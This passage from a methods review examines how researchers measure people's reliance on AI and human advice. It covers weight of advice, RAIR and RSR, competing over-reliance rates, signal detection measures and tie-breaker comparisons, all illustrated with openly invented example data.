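The average weight people give advice makes it hard to judge how much accuracy they lose by underweighting it. With two equally accurate sources, someone who gave every piece of advice a weight of 0.3 would cut her average squared error by 42%, close to the 50% she would get by taking the midpoint. But if she averaged 0.3 by adopting the advice 30% of the time and ignoring it otherwise, without being able to tell which number was better, her average squared error would not fall. *Seeking advice* describes people as combining their own estimate with advice in only some cases, so much of the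 loss probably comes from the cases in which they don't combine the two.

WOA also leaves out some of the benefit of advice. Schultze and colleagues asked students to estimate distances between European capitals. In three experiments, advice improved their initial estimates on later questions, particularly when the advice was good. WOA doesn't capture this improvement because it only measures how far people move from their initial estimate on each question.

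### The same advice with a human or an AI label

Many researchers cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey as evidence of algorithm aversion, a general reluctance to rely on algorithms. Logg and colleagues point out that its finding was narrower. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and a human one, either their own or another participant's. Those who had seen the algorithm make mistakes were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average. In the control conditions, people chose the algorithm's estimate more often than the human estimate.

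A choice between an algorithm and oneself also mixes distrust of algorithms with a general tendency to discount advice, because people discount advice from other humans too. To separate the two, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and varied only its stated source. In their first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, then saw the figure of 163 pounds, the average of 415 earlier guesses. Accurate final answers entered them into a draw for $10. Half read that the figure was the average estimate of past participants, and half that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates, both of which were true.

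The average WOA was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Logg and colleagues call this preference "algorithm appreciation". They found it again when people forecast song popularity and predicted romantic attraction. They also asked researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected the opposite.

The photographed man weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect and both groups gave it too little weight. The label helped here, but this result is not evidence that people would have been more cautious about an algorithm that was wrong. WOA also varied far more among individuals than between the groups. Its standard deviation within each group was about 0.36, more than twice the difference between the two averages.

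In a later experiment, national security professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice than members of the public did, which made their estimates less accurate. Rebholz reanalysed that experiment with the mixed-effects model. Members of the public again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals gave both about the same weight, and less than the public did. The professionals may therefore have been reluctant to take advice from any source, rather than distrustful of algorithms in particular.

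The kind of question also seems to matter. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred friends to recommender systems for books, films and jokes, where no outside standard of accuracy exists. They also cite work in which people given logic problems agreed more with an argument when it supposedly came from a computer.

Research on patients has more often found a preference for humans. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* summarizes a growing number of studies in which people preferred and followed a physician's advice over an AI's. It reports mixed results where the AI only assisted the physician. One proposed reason for this preference is that people think an algorithm will overlook what is unusual about their own case.

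The effects can be small. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* attributed health advice to a human nurse, an AI nurse or ChatGPT. In one part of the study, the label accounted for about 3% of the variation in how credible people found the advice, and about 1% of the variation in whether they thought a character in the story should take it (both are partial eta squared, which sets aside variation due to the experiment's other factors). In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, the odds that people said they were likely rather than unlikely to act on a doctor's recommendation were 16% lower when the doctor had support from an AI than when the doctor had other support. For example, if 80 of every 100 people who gave one of those two answers would say "likely" with other support, about 77 would say it with AI support. These studies measured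 attitudes and intentions, which are closer to trust than to reliance.

Physicians who receive advice may react differently from patients. The news article *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomized study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly identical rates, regardless of which source they believed the advice came from. Perhaps physicians can judge such advice by its content and need the label less. But they may have already agreed with some of the recommendations they adopted, so the similar rates don't establish that they relied equally on both sources.

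## Measuring advice use in choices between options

When people choose between options, researchers measure advice use by counting cases, because a person can't move part of the way towards the advice. A doctor deciding whether an X-ray shows a fracture either keeps her answer or switches to the AI's. Her weight of advice would therefore be 0 or 1, and it would be undefined whenever she and the AI agreed from the start.

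### The eight combinations

The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table sorts 100 invented yes-or-no cases into them, assuming that the person never changes an answer the AI agrees with. The last column gives Schemmer and colleagues' names, which cover only the four combinations in which the person and the AI initially disagree.

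| Initial answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 45 | |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 9 | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 10 | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | |

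The person's initial answers are right in 60 cases and the AI's in 70. With the AI's help, the person gets 64 right. The person and the AI initially disagree in 40 cases, which are shown in the four middle rows.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used all the measures in the next table in an experiment where 249 participants answered logic questions. The results in the table come from the 100 invented cases.

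| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Share of all final answers that match the AI's | (45 + 6 + 10 + 15) ÷ 100 | 76% |
| Switch fraction | Share of initial disagreements in which the person changes to the AI's answer | (6 + 10) ÷ 40 | 40% |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | Share of initial disagreements in which the final answer is right | (9 + 10) ÷ 40 | 47.5% |
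| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person adopts the AI's answer | 10 ÷ 25 | 40% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person keeps the right answer | 9 ÷ 15 | 60% |
| Final accuracy | Share of all final answers that are right | (45 + 9 + 10) ÷ 100 | 64% |

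The agreement fraction is the least informative of these. An agreement of 76% overstates reliance, because 60 of the 76 matches existed before the person saw any advice. Agreement is also a poor guide to accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and a person who follows it two-thirds of the time. She gets everything right if she overrides it only when it is wrong, but her accuracy is 33.3% if she overrides it only when it is right. By the same reasoning, a person who agrees 76% of the time with an AI that is right in 70 cases could have a final accuracy anywhere from 46% to 94%.

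The switch fraction excludes initial agreement, but it counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. Accuracy under initial disagreement accounts for correctness. For comparison with the 47.5%, always following the AI would have scored 62.5% on those 40 cases, and never following it would have scored 37.5%.

RAIR and RSR separate the two kinds of disagreement. Neither is very informative alone, because someone who always switches has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never switches has the reverse. The person in the example switches 40% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, which shows some willingness to follow advice but no discrimination between right and wrong advice. Discrimination needs separate measures.

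With more than two options, a person and an AI can both be wrong and still disagree. Suppose they disagree in five of the 15 cases where both are wrong, and the person switches to the AI's wrong answer in four of them. The switch fraction rises to 20 ÷ 45, or 44%, and accuracy under initial disagreement falls to 19 ÷ 45, or 42%. RAIR and RSR stay the same because they count only cases where one of the two was right. He and colleagues used questions with four options, so their measures covered slightly different sets of cases.

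### Three rates of over-reliance from the same data

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, but researchers divide the number of such cases by different totals. The table shows the resulting over-reliance rates for the 100 invented cases, along with the corresponding under-reliance rates.

| Denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong advice (or, for under-reliance, all correct advice) | 21 ÷ 30 = 70% | 15 ÷ 70 = 21% |
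| Wrong (or correct) advice that the person first disagreed with | 6 ÷ 15 = 40% | 15 ÷ 25 = 60% |
| All initial disagreements | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% | 15 ÷ 40 = 37.5% |

The choice of method can reverse a study's conclusion. The first method indicates that this person's main problem is following the AI too much, while the other two indicate that it is following the AI too little.

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) call the first method the traditional view and cite a 2023 paper by Vasconcelos and colleagues as an example. They object that this method ignores the initial answer. In the invented data, 15 of the 21 cases of "over-reliance" are errors the person had already made in the initial answer. Someone who never looked at the advice would still have an over-reliance score of 15 ÷ 30, or 50%.

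Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, use the second method. They found that doctors accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when they trusted it highly and 8% when they trusted it less. These percentages leave out any misdiagnosis that the doctor had already made. In a yes-or-no task, over-reliance measured this way equals 100% minus RSR.

The third method appears in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis' review. A drawback is that the over-reliance rate can fall without any change in how people treat wrong advice. If the AI improved so that it was wrong in only five of the 40 disagreements, and the person still followed it in 40% of those five, the rate would drop from 15% to 5%.

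*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a fourth version. Teams answered questions with help from two AI systems, which misled them in 1.7% of the cases in which they were initially correct. Those cases include many in which the advice was also right and could not have misled them. The same calculation on the invented data gives 6 ÷ 60, or 10%.

A percentage for over-reliance is therefore hard to interpret unless the study gives its denominator. The safest practice is to publish the counts for all eight combinations so that readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

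### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis found three definitions of appropriate reliance in the 22 studies they reviewed. Ten studies used the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final answer. Ten used what the review calls the appropriateness view, which is based on RAIR and RSR. The other two used a "dominance" view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023 to describe whether technology leads people to make better or worse decisions.

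The same behaviour can have contradictory names under these views. Switching from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is appropriate reliance in the first view, correct AI reliance in the second, and "beneficial over-reliance" in the dominance view, although most people would take over-reliance to be a mistake.

The review counted these measures (a study could use several):

| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
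|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 7 or 8 (the text and the table differ) |
| Accuracy under initial disagreement | 5 |

Five more studies measured over-reliance than under-reliance, so the literature is better placed to detect people following bad advice than people ignoring good advice. The 13 studies of over-reliance also didn't all measure the same thing. They include the one by Vasconcelos and colleagues, whose definition doesn't match the formula in the review's own appendix. (Anyone who takes formulas from that appendix should also know that it prints weight of advice upside down.)

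The review's counts describe a fairly narrow literature. Twenty of the 22 studies tested laypeople or crowdworkers, and in seven the AI was simulated.

### The hotel-review experiment

Schemmer and colleagues introduced RAIR and RSR together as a measure of appropriate reliance and tested it in their experiment on fake hotel reviews. They recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned them to see the AI's prediction either alone or with an explanation. The explanation highlighted the words that had influenced the prediction, using colour to show the direction and strength of their influence. The researchers excluded one person, leaving 100 participants without explanations and 99 with them.

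The AI was a conventional text classifier with an accuracy of 86%, but it was right on only half of the 16 reviews each participant saw. These were four genuine reviews that the AI had labelled correctly, four genuine ones it had labelled wrongly, and the same numbers of fake ones. This selection gave the researchers far more cases of wrong advice than a random sample would have, which they needed to measure RSR. They did not tell participants the AI's accuracy or give them feedback after two practice reviews.

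| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

Explanations raised RAIR by about nine percentage points, which was borderline significant (p = 0.05). The small fall in RSR was not significant. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points after advice with explanations and fell by 1.6 points after advice alone, and these changes differed significantly (p = 0.02). However, the two groups' final accuracy did not differ significantly, and part of the difference in changes comes from the explanation group's slightly lower starting accuracy.

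Without explanations, people switched to the AI's answer in about 28% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (an RSR of 71.9%), and in about 30% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues interpret the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but the two rates are so similar that they give little support for this. People who kept their own answer about 70% of the time, regardless of whether the AI was right, would produce similar results. With explanations, the two rates were about 31% and 39%, which is some sign that people were better at choosing when to switch.

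The task may have given participants little chance to do so, because their answers before seeing any advice were only slightly more accurate than chance, and someone who can't recognise a fake review will struggle to recognise a wrong prediction about one. The researchers also suspect that answering first made participants stick to their initial answers, which would have lowered RAIR.

RAIR and RSR have no threshold above which reliance becomes appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues therefore set one by performance and call reliance appropriate if it produces complementarity, meaning that people with the AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone. If people never change an answer the AI agrees with, they outperform the AI when:

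RSR × (cases where only the person was first right) > (1 − RAIR) × (cases where only the AI was right)

In the invented example, the left side is 0.6 × 15 = 9 and the right side is 0.6 × 25 = 15. The person corrects nine of the AI's errors but gets 15 cases wrong that the AI got right, so the person scores six points below the AI's 70. In the experiment, accuracy after advice was not significantly higher than before it, so neither group met the researchers' definition of appropriate reliance.

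### Leaving out the cases of agreement

RAIR and RSR exclude every case in which the person and the AI agree at the start, which is 60 of the 100 invented cases. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for this. If the person keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she changes it, they doubt that "reliance" is the right word. They also see an ethical difference between an AI that talks someone out of a correct diagnosis and one that repeats a mistake the person had already made.

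He and colleagues also exclude these cases from their measures of appropriate reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) does the same when it applies RAIR and RSR to a choice between three diseases.

An AI's agreement can affect people even when their answers don't change. For example, a doctor might be about to recheck a wrong diagnosis but keep it because the AI agrees. RAIR and RSR miss this harm because her answer stays the same. *AI, Take the Wheel* reports some evidence that confirmation matters. When one of the two AIs agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time, a higher rate than usual. If the team had only had the AI that agreed with it, RAIR would have excluded the case.

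A second objection, raised by Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) in *Under what influence*, is that rates like RAIR and RSR are less precise because they use only part of the sample. In the invented example, RSR uses 15 of the 100 cases. If the cases are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 80%, compared with about 54% to 73% for final accuracy, which uses all 100.

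The problem is worse for individual participants. He and colleagues gave people questions in batches of six, and the AI was wrong on two questions in each batch. A participant's RSR for a batch could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and it was undefined if she had got both of those questions wrong on her own.

The same selection complicates comparisons between people of different skill. RAIR only covers questions that a person first got wrong. For an expert these are mostly hard questions, but for a novice they include easy ones, where the right answer may look obvious once the AI suggests it. A novice could then have a higher RAIR than an expert without being any better at using advice.

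This doesn't invalidate RAIR and RSR as measures of how people resolve disagreements with AI advice. An experimenter can study the effect of advice that agrees with a person's initial answer by collecting confidence ratings before and after the advice, or by including a group that answers twice without advice.

### Measures of influence

Campagner, Cabitza and colleagues developed a set of measures that also include cases where the person's first answer agreed with the AI's advice. They applied them to four earlier studies in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's advice and answered again. They report 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions in total, although the four samples as described add up to 314 people. About 12,000 of the decisions come from the endoscopy study, so that study dominates any pooled result.

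Their influence index is the rise in agreement with the AI between the initial and the final answer, after correcting both for chance. Suppose that in the invented example the person and the AI each answer "yes" half the time, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Initial agreement of 60% is then (60 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) = 0.20 after correction, and final agreement of 76% is 0.52, so the index is 0.32. It measures how far the AI moved people, whether or not the advice was right.

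Two further measures do consider correctness. The first compares the odds of abandoning a right answer for the AI's wrong one with the odds of keeping it. Both odds are calculated over all cases:

(6 ÷ 94) ÷ (9 ÷ 91) = 0.65

Campagner and colleagues call this ratio automation bias, though the term usually covers more than this. A value above 1 means people gave in to wrong advice more often than they resisted it. The second ratio, self-anchoring bias, makes the same comparison for correct advice. In the example it is (15 ÷ 85) ÷ (10 ÷ 90) = 1.59, so the person rejected correct advice more often than she accepted it.

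These ratios are probably no more precise than RAIR and RSR, although the researchers argue that they are because they use the whole sample. If the example had 900 more cases in which the person and the AI agreed, the first ratio would only move from 0.65 to 0.66, because nearly all its information about wrong advice comes from the same 15 cases. By the researchers' own formula, the ratio equals 1 when RSR is 50% and has no finite value when RSR is zero, but they state that it equals 1 when RSR is zero.

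Their measure of appropriate reliance is more original. It counts the cases in which people adopt correct advice or reject wrong advice and arrive at the right answer. It also counts cases in which the person and the advice agree, if confidence rises when both are right or falls when both are wrong. Suppose confidence rises in 30 of the 45 invented cases where both are right and falls in five of the 15 where both are wrong. The score is then (10 + 9 + 30 + 5) ÷ 100 = 54%.

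This measure lets a researcher record the effect of confirmation. But it penalizes a specialist who is right and rates her confidence at the top of the scale before seeing the advice, because her rating cannot rise when the AI agrees.

The main results were:

| | Endoscopy | X-ray | Heart tracing (ECG) | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 274 | 7 | 21 | 12 |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 81% | 72% | 79% | 71% |
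| Answers changed to the AI's, out of all cases | 7% | 19% | 10% | 3% |
| Influence index | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring bias ratio | 1.90 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 51% | 46% | 52% | 28% |

Agreement was almost the same in the X-ray and MRI studies, yet clinicians changed to the AI's answer about six times as often in the first. The MRI radiologists were already right 79% of the time on their own, and most of their agreement with the AI came from having reached the same diagnosis independently. When they disagreed with correct advice, they usually rejected it. (Campagner and colleagues equate the third row with the switch fraction, but they divide by all cases rather than by disagreements. On the invented data their version gives 16%, not 40%.)

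Some of these figures should be read with caution. The X-ray study covered only 84 decisions, with seven orthopaedists each judging 12 images. The MRI study's overall influence index of zero is hard to reconcile with its results for subgroups of the same radiologists, which are all positive and range from 0.03 to 0.18. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each video clip a second time with the AI's markings on it, so some of the changes attributed to the AI may have come from seeing the clip again.

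## Separating willingness to follow advice from the ability to judge it

The person in the 100-case table switched to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements, both when the advice was correct and when it was wrong. Her relative self-reliance (RSR) of 60% is what someone would get on average by switching at random in 40% of disagreements.

Such a person can't outperform both herself and the AI. If she switches in a share h of disagreements, regardless of who is right, and never abandons an answer the AI agrees with, then:

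final accuracy = (1 − h) × her initial accuracy + h × the AI's accuracy

In the example, this is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 70% = 64%. A weighted average can't exceed the larger of its two numbers, so she can beat the AI's 70% only by following correct advice more often than wrong advice.

### Signal detection applied to advice

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they give one of the two answers. A radiologist may find more tumours than a colleague because she recognises them better, or because she is readier to call a shadow a tumour.

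With advice, the task is to tell correct advice from wrong advice when it conflicts with one's initial answer. The hit rate is the share of this correct advice that a person follows, which is the same as relative AI reliance (RAIR). The false-alarm rate is the share of this wrong advice that she follows, which in a yes-or-no task is 1 − RSR. Two numbers then describe her behaviour:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

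c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The theory assumes that a person finds each piece of advice more or less convincing and follows it if it is convincing enough to pass her cut-off. How convincing she finds advice follows one bell curve when the advice is correct and another of the same width when it is wrong. The distance between the two peaks is d′ ("d prime"), which measures discrimination. The response criterion, c, is the position of her cut-off. It is positive if she tends to reject advice and negative if she tends to accept it.

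| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person in the example | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Someone who follows more advice but discriminates no better | 70% | 70% | 0 | −0.52 |
| Someone who discriminates | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 |

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that accuracy and agreement, the usual measures in this field, don't reveal whether an AI system's design has shifted people's criterion. Two systems could lead to the same number of correct decisions but different kinds of error.

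The calculation fails when a rate is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. Such rates are common when each participant sees few cases. Suppose a participant initially disagrees with eight correct pieces of advice and follows six of them, and initially disagrees with four wrong pieces and follows none. Her false-alarm rate is 0 and her d′ is infinite, but four cases are too few to show that she would never follow wrong advice.

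A common remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of times she followed the advice and 1 to the number of opportunities. Her hit rate becomes 6.5 ÷ 9 = 72%, her false-alarm rate becomes 0.5 ÷ 5 = 10%, and her d′ is 1.87. If she had received 40 wrong pieces of advice and rejected them all, the same correction would give a d′ of 2.84. The corrected score therefore depends partly on the number of cases, which makes it hard to compare participants who faced different numbers of them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) recommend estimating d′ across several tasks for this reason in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*. They apply the theory to a test they are developing commercially, in which people check AI-assisted work for mistakes.

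Researchers also differ in when they use the correction. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), in which participants had to tell AI teammates from human ones, corrected only rates of 0 or 1. Other studies correct every participant's rates. Researchers should state which rule they followed.

A high d′ doesn't necessarily mean that someone is good at evaluating the AI. When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so recognising that the advice is correct is the same as recognising that one's own answer is wrong. A doctor who knows when she is guessing could have a high d′ without knowing anything about the AI's strengths.

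### The hotel reviews again

Schemmer and colleagues did not calculate d′, but their group averages allow a rough estimate. Participants who saw advice without explanations followed 29.6% of the correct advice they disagreed with and 28.1% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.04 and a criterion of about 0.56. With a d′ so close to zero, their RSR of 72% mostly reflects the general tendency to reject advice that the positive criterion indicates.

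The group that also saw explanations followed 38.9% of the correct advice and 30.6% of the wrong advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.23 and a criterion of about 0.40. Its participants were more willing to follow advice and perhaps slightly better at judging it. If explanations had changed only the criterion, RSR would have fallen to about 63%, but it was 69.5%, with a standard error of about 3 points. This somewhat supports the researchers' claim that explanations did more than increase switching, although a d′ of 0.23 is still low.

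Group averages can understate how well people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. Suppose one person follows 90% of correct advice and 70% of wrong advice, and another follows 30% and 10%. Each has a d′ of 0.76, but their average rates of 60% and 40% give a d′ of only 0.51 because the two people have different criteria for following advice. When individual data are available, it is better to fit a model that lets the criterion vary between people.

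### How discrimination affects accuracy

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that links the hit and false-alarm rates to final accuracy. If p is the person's initial accuracy and a is the AI's:

final accuracy = p × a + p × (1 − a) × (1 − false-alarm rate) + (1 − p) × a × hit rate

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right from the start, where the person keeps a right answer against wrong advice, and where she switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. The formula assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's and that she never abandons an answer the AI agrees with.

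Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, and that she follows 34% of correct and 20% of wrong opposing advice. These two rates are the averages that Berger and colleagues found in real data. Her final accuracy is then:

0.56 + 0.112 + 0.082 = 0.754, or about 75%

The advice helps her, but she would do better by copying the AI every time. Becoming more suspicious would not solve this. Even if she rejected all the wrong advice and still followed 34% of the correct advice, she would reach only 78% accuracy. To pass 80% while still following 20% of the wrong advice, she would have to follow more than 53% of the correct advice.

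Her d′ is 0.43 and her criterion is 0.63. The next table shows how accurate she could become by changing one or both.

| | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her present behaviour | 34% | 20% | 0.43 | 75.4% |
| Same discrimination, best criterion | 93% | 85% | 0.43 | 80.4% |
| Better discrimination, best criterion | 85% | 52% | 1 | 83.2% |
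| Much better discrimination, best criterion | 90% | 23% | 2 | 88.3% |
| Perfect discrimination | 100% | 0% | infinite | 94.0% |

Given how well she can currently tell good advice from bad, she does best by following nearly all of the AI's advice, and she then beats the AI by less than half a point. It is fair to ask whether that gain justifies involving her. She can achieve a larger one only by getting better at judging the advice.

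The best criterion also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is, as Peh and colleagues point out. The table treats all errors as equally bad. If following wrong advice were three times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, the same person should follow only about 14% of correct opposing advice and 6% of wrong opposing advice. She would then be less accurate, but her errors would do less harm overall, so a low rate of following advice is not always a sign of stubbornness.

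### Ten datasets and a second human

Berger and colleagues reanalysed ten datasets with 41,809 yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, classifying growths found during colonoscopies, spotting deepfakes and fake hotel reviews, judging news headlines, and predicting re-arrest. The AI was right 77% of the time on average, and it disagreed with people in about a third of cases.

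When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. They therefore had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but they mostly kept their own answers.

These averages are less reliable than the number of decisions suggests. In four of the ten datasets, the people who received advice had given no initial answers, so the researchers estimated how often advice changed decisions by comparing these people with an unaided group. They entered a rate of zero wherever the comparison gave an impossible value or the unaided group already agreed unanimously with the AI. In the two colonoscopy datasets, doctors had given their initial answers at least two weeks earlier, so some of their apparent changes of mind may just be inconsistency in judging the same video twice.

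The researchers compared giving people AI advice with an alternative they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. The researchers calculated the results of this procedure by pairing the answers of people who had worked without AI, rather than by running it with new participants.

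Using a second person as a tie-breaker was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although the smallest difference was negligible. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). This required a second person's time in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. Less skilled people gained the most, about 8 points, compared with about 2 points for the most skilled. People did worse with a low-performing tie-breaker than with AI advice.

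The procedure was more accurate than advised people on average because the AI was usually right. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. A hospital that worried mainly about the AI's mistakes might reasonably prefer to let advised people decide.

The tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements when it was right and 53% when it was wrong. Treating these as hit and false-alarm rates gives a d′ of about 0.48, barely above the 0.43 for people who saw the advice. The criterion, however, moves from 0.63 to −0.31, a large shift toward choosing the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer results of advised people: they are too poor at telling right advice from wrong, and they follow too little advice. The pooled rates suggest that the procedure does little about the first problem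 and gains mostly by correcting the second.

People and AI also make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, a tie-breaker who is right 70% of the time would reject the AI's answer in 70% of the disagreements where the AI is wrong. In the data, tie-breakers did so in only 47%, presumably because cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too. In the earlier example, the procedure would be 82.6% accurate if errors were independent. With the observed rates, it would be 79.6% accurate, about four points better than advice but no better than the AI alone.

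The right remedy can differ from task to task. On the fake hotel reviews in this collection, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, so people could have matched the tie-break procedure just by following more advice. On book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Following more advice would not have helped there, and people would have needed to get much better at telling good advice from bad.

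### Comparing people with a rational decision-maker

Guo and colleagues also separate how often people follow advice from how well they choose when to follow it, but they express both in terms of lost performance. They compare people with an imaginary rational decision-maker who chooses between the person's initial answer and the AI's. For the 100-case table, the comparison needs four numbers:

| Quantity | Correct answers out of 100 |
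|---|---|
| Rational baseline: always use whichever source is better overall, here the AI | 70 |
| Rational benchmark: choose the right answer whenever the person or the AI has it | 85 |
| Best possible result with the person's actual number of switches | 76 |
| The person's actual result | 64 |

The benchmark is 45 + 15 + 25 = 85, because both sources are wrong in the remaining 15 cases. The person switched 16 times. If all 16 switches had been to correct answers, she would have got 45 + 15 + 16 = 76 right.

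The 15 points between the baseline and the benchmark are the most that combining the two sources could add. Guo and colleagues use this range as their unit:

reliance loss = (85 − 76) ÷ 15 = 0.6

discrimination loss = (76 − 64) ÷ 15 = 0.8

Reliance loss comes from switching too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from switching in the wrong cases. Her two losses add up to 1.4, and any total above 1 means that the person did worse than the baseline.

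Guo and colleagues define over-reliance as switching more often overall than the rational decision-maker would, and under-reliance as switching less often. The terms do not refer to following wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. The rational decision-maker would switch in 25 of the 40 disagreements, or 62.5%. The person switched in 40% of them, so by this definition she under-relies on the AI.

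Switching more often would gain her the full nine points of reliance loss only if she chose perfectly when to switch. If she switched in 62.5% of disagreements but still couldn't tell correct advice from wrong, she would get about 66 right, a gain of only two.

The benchmark of 85 is an upper bound that no real person should expect to reach, because it assumes the rational decision-maker knows who is right in every case. A real decision-maker would have only the case and the two answers to go on. If nothing about the cases indicated when the AI was likely to fail, her best policy would be to follow it every time, and the true benchmark would be 70.

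Suppose the cases are reviews and their length is the only useful clue. Of the 40 disagreements, 24 concern short reviews, and the AI is right on 19 of them. The other 16 concern long reviews, and the AI is right on six. The best policy is to follow the AI on short reviews and the person on long ones, which gives 45 + 19 + 10 = 74 correct answers. The range shrinks from 15 points to four, so the same shortfall is a much larger fraction of it.

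Guo and colleagues face this problem because almost every case in a typical experiment is unique, so the data can't show how often the AI would be right on cases just like it. They report the upper bound and check it against a lower one. For the lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better source for each group, and test on separate data whether the pattern holds. Both methods led to the same conclusions.

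Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In a 2019 study by Lai and Tan, people judged hotel reviews with different amounts of help from an AI. The AI was so much better than the participants that the rational baseline exceeded their performance in every condition, and the benchmark was only slightly higher than the baseline. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity because people had almost nothing to add.

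They also found that telling participants the AI's accuracy produced a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap of influential words, but a similar reliance loss. They suggest that the accuracy figure helped people tell when the AI was the better source, but it is not obvious how, because the figure was the same for every review.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate, including some from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People with AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, but explanations did not improve their performance further, and the researchers suspected that explanations made people follow the AI too much. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this reduced their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss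 came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so persuading people to trust it less would have achieved little.

In the third experiment, the re-arrest study by Fogliato and colleagues, people who saw the risk tool's estimate immediately were about as accurate as people who answered before seeing it. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first may have brought the amount of switching closer to the ideal without helping people choose the right cases. This is tentative because people who saw the estimate immediately gave no initial answers, so calculating how often they switched requires a substitute for those answers. In both groups, people made better use of the tool when they stated a probability than when they answered yes or no.

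### What agreement alone can reveal

In a one-stage design, researchers don't know which answers the AI changed. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out what they can still learn in a yes-or-no task from the agreement fraction, the AI's accuracy and the final accuracy. The starting point is that every answer that departs from the AI's either corrects a mistake or creates one:

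final accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases where the person corrects the AI − share of cases where she rejects a right answer

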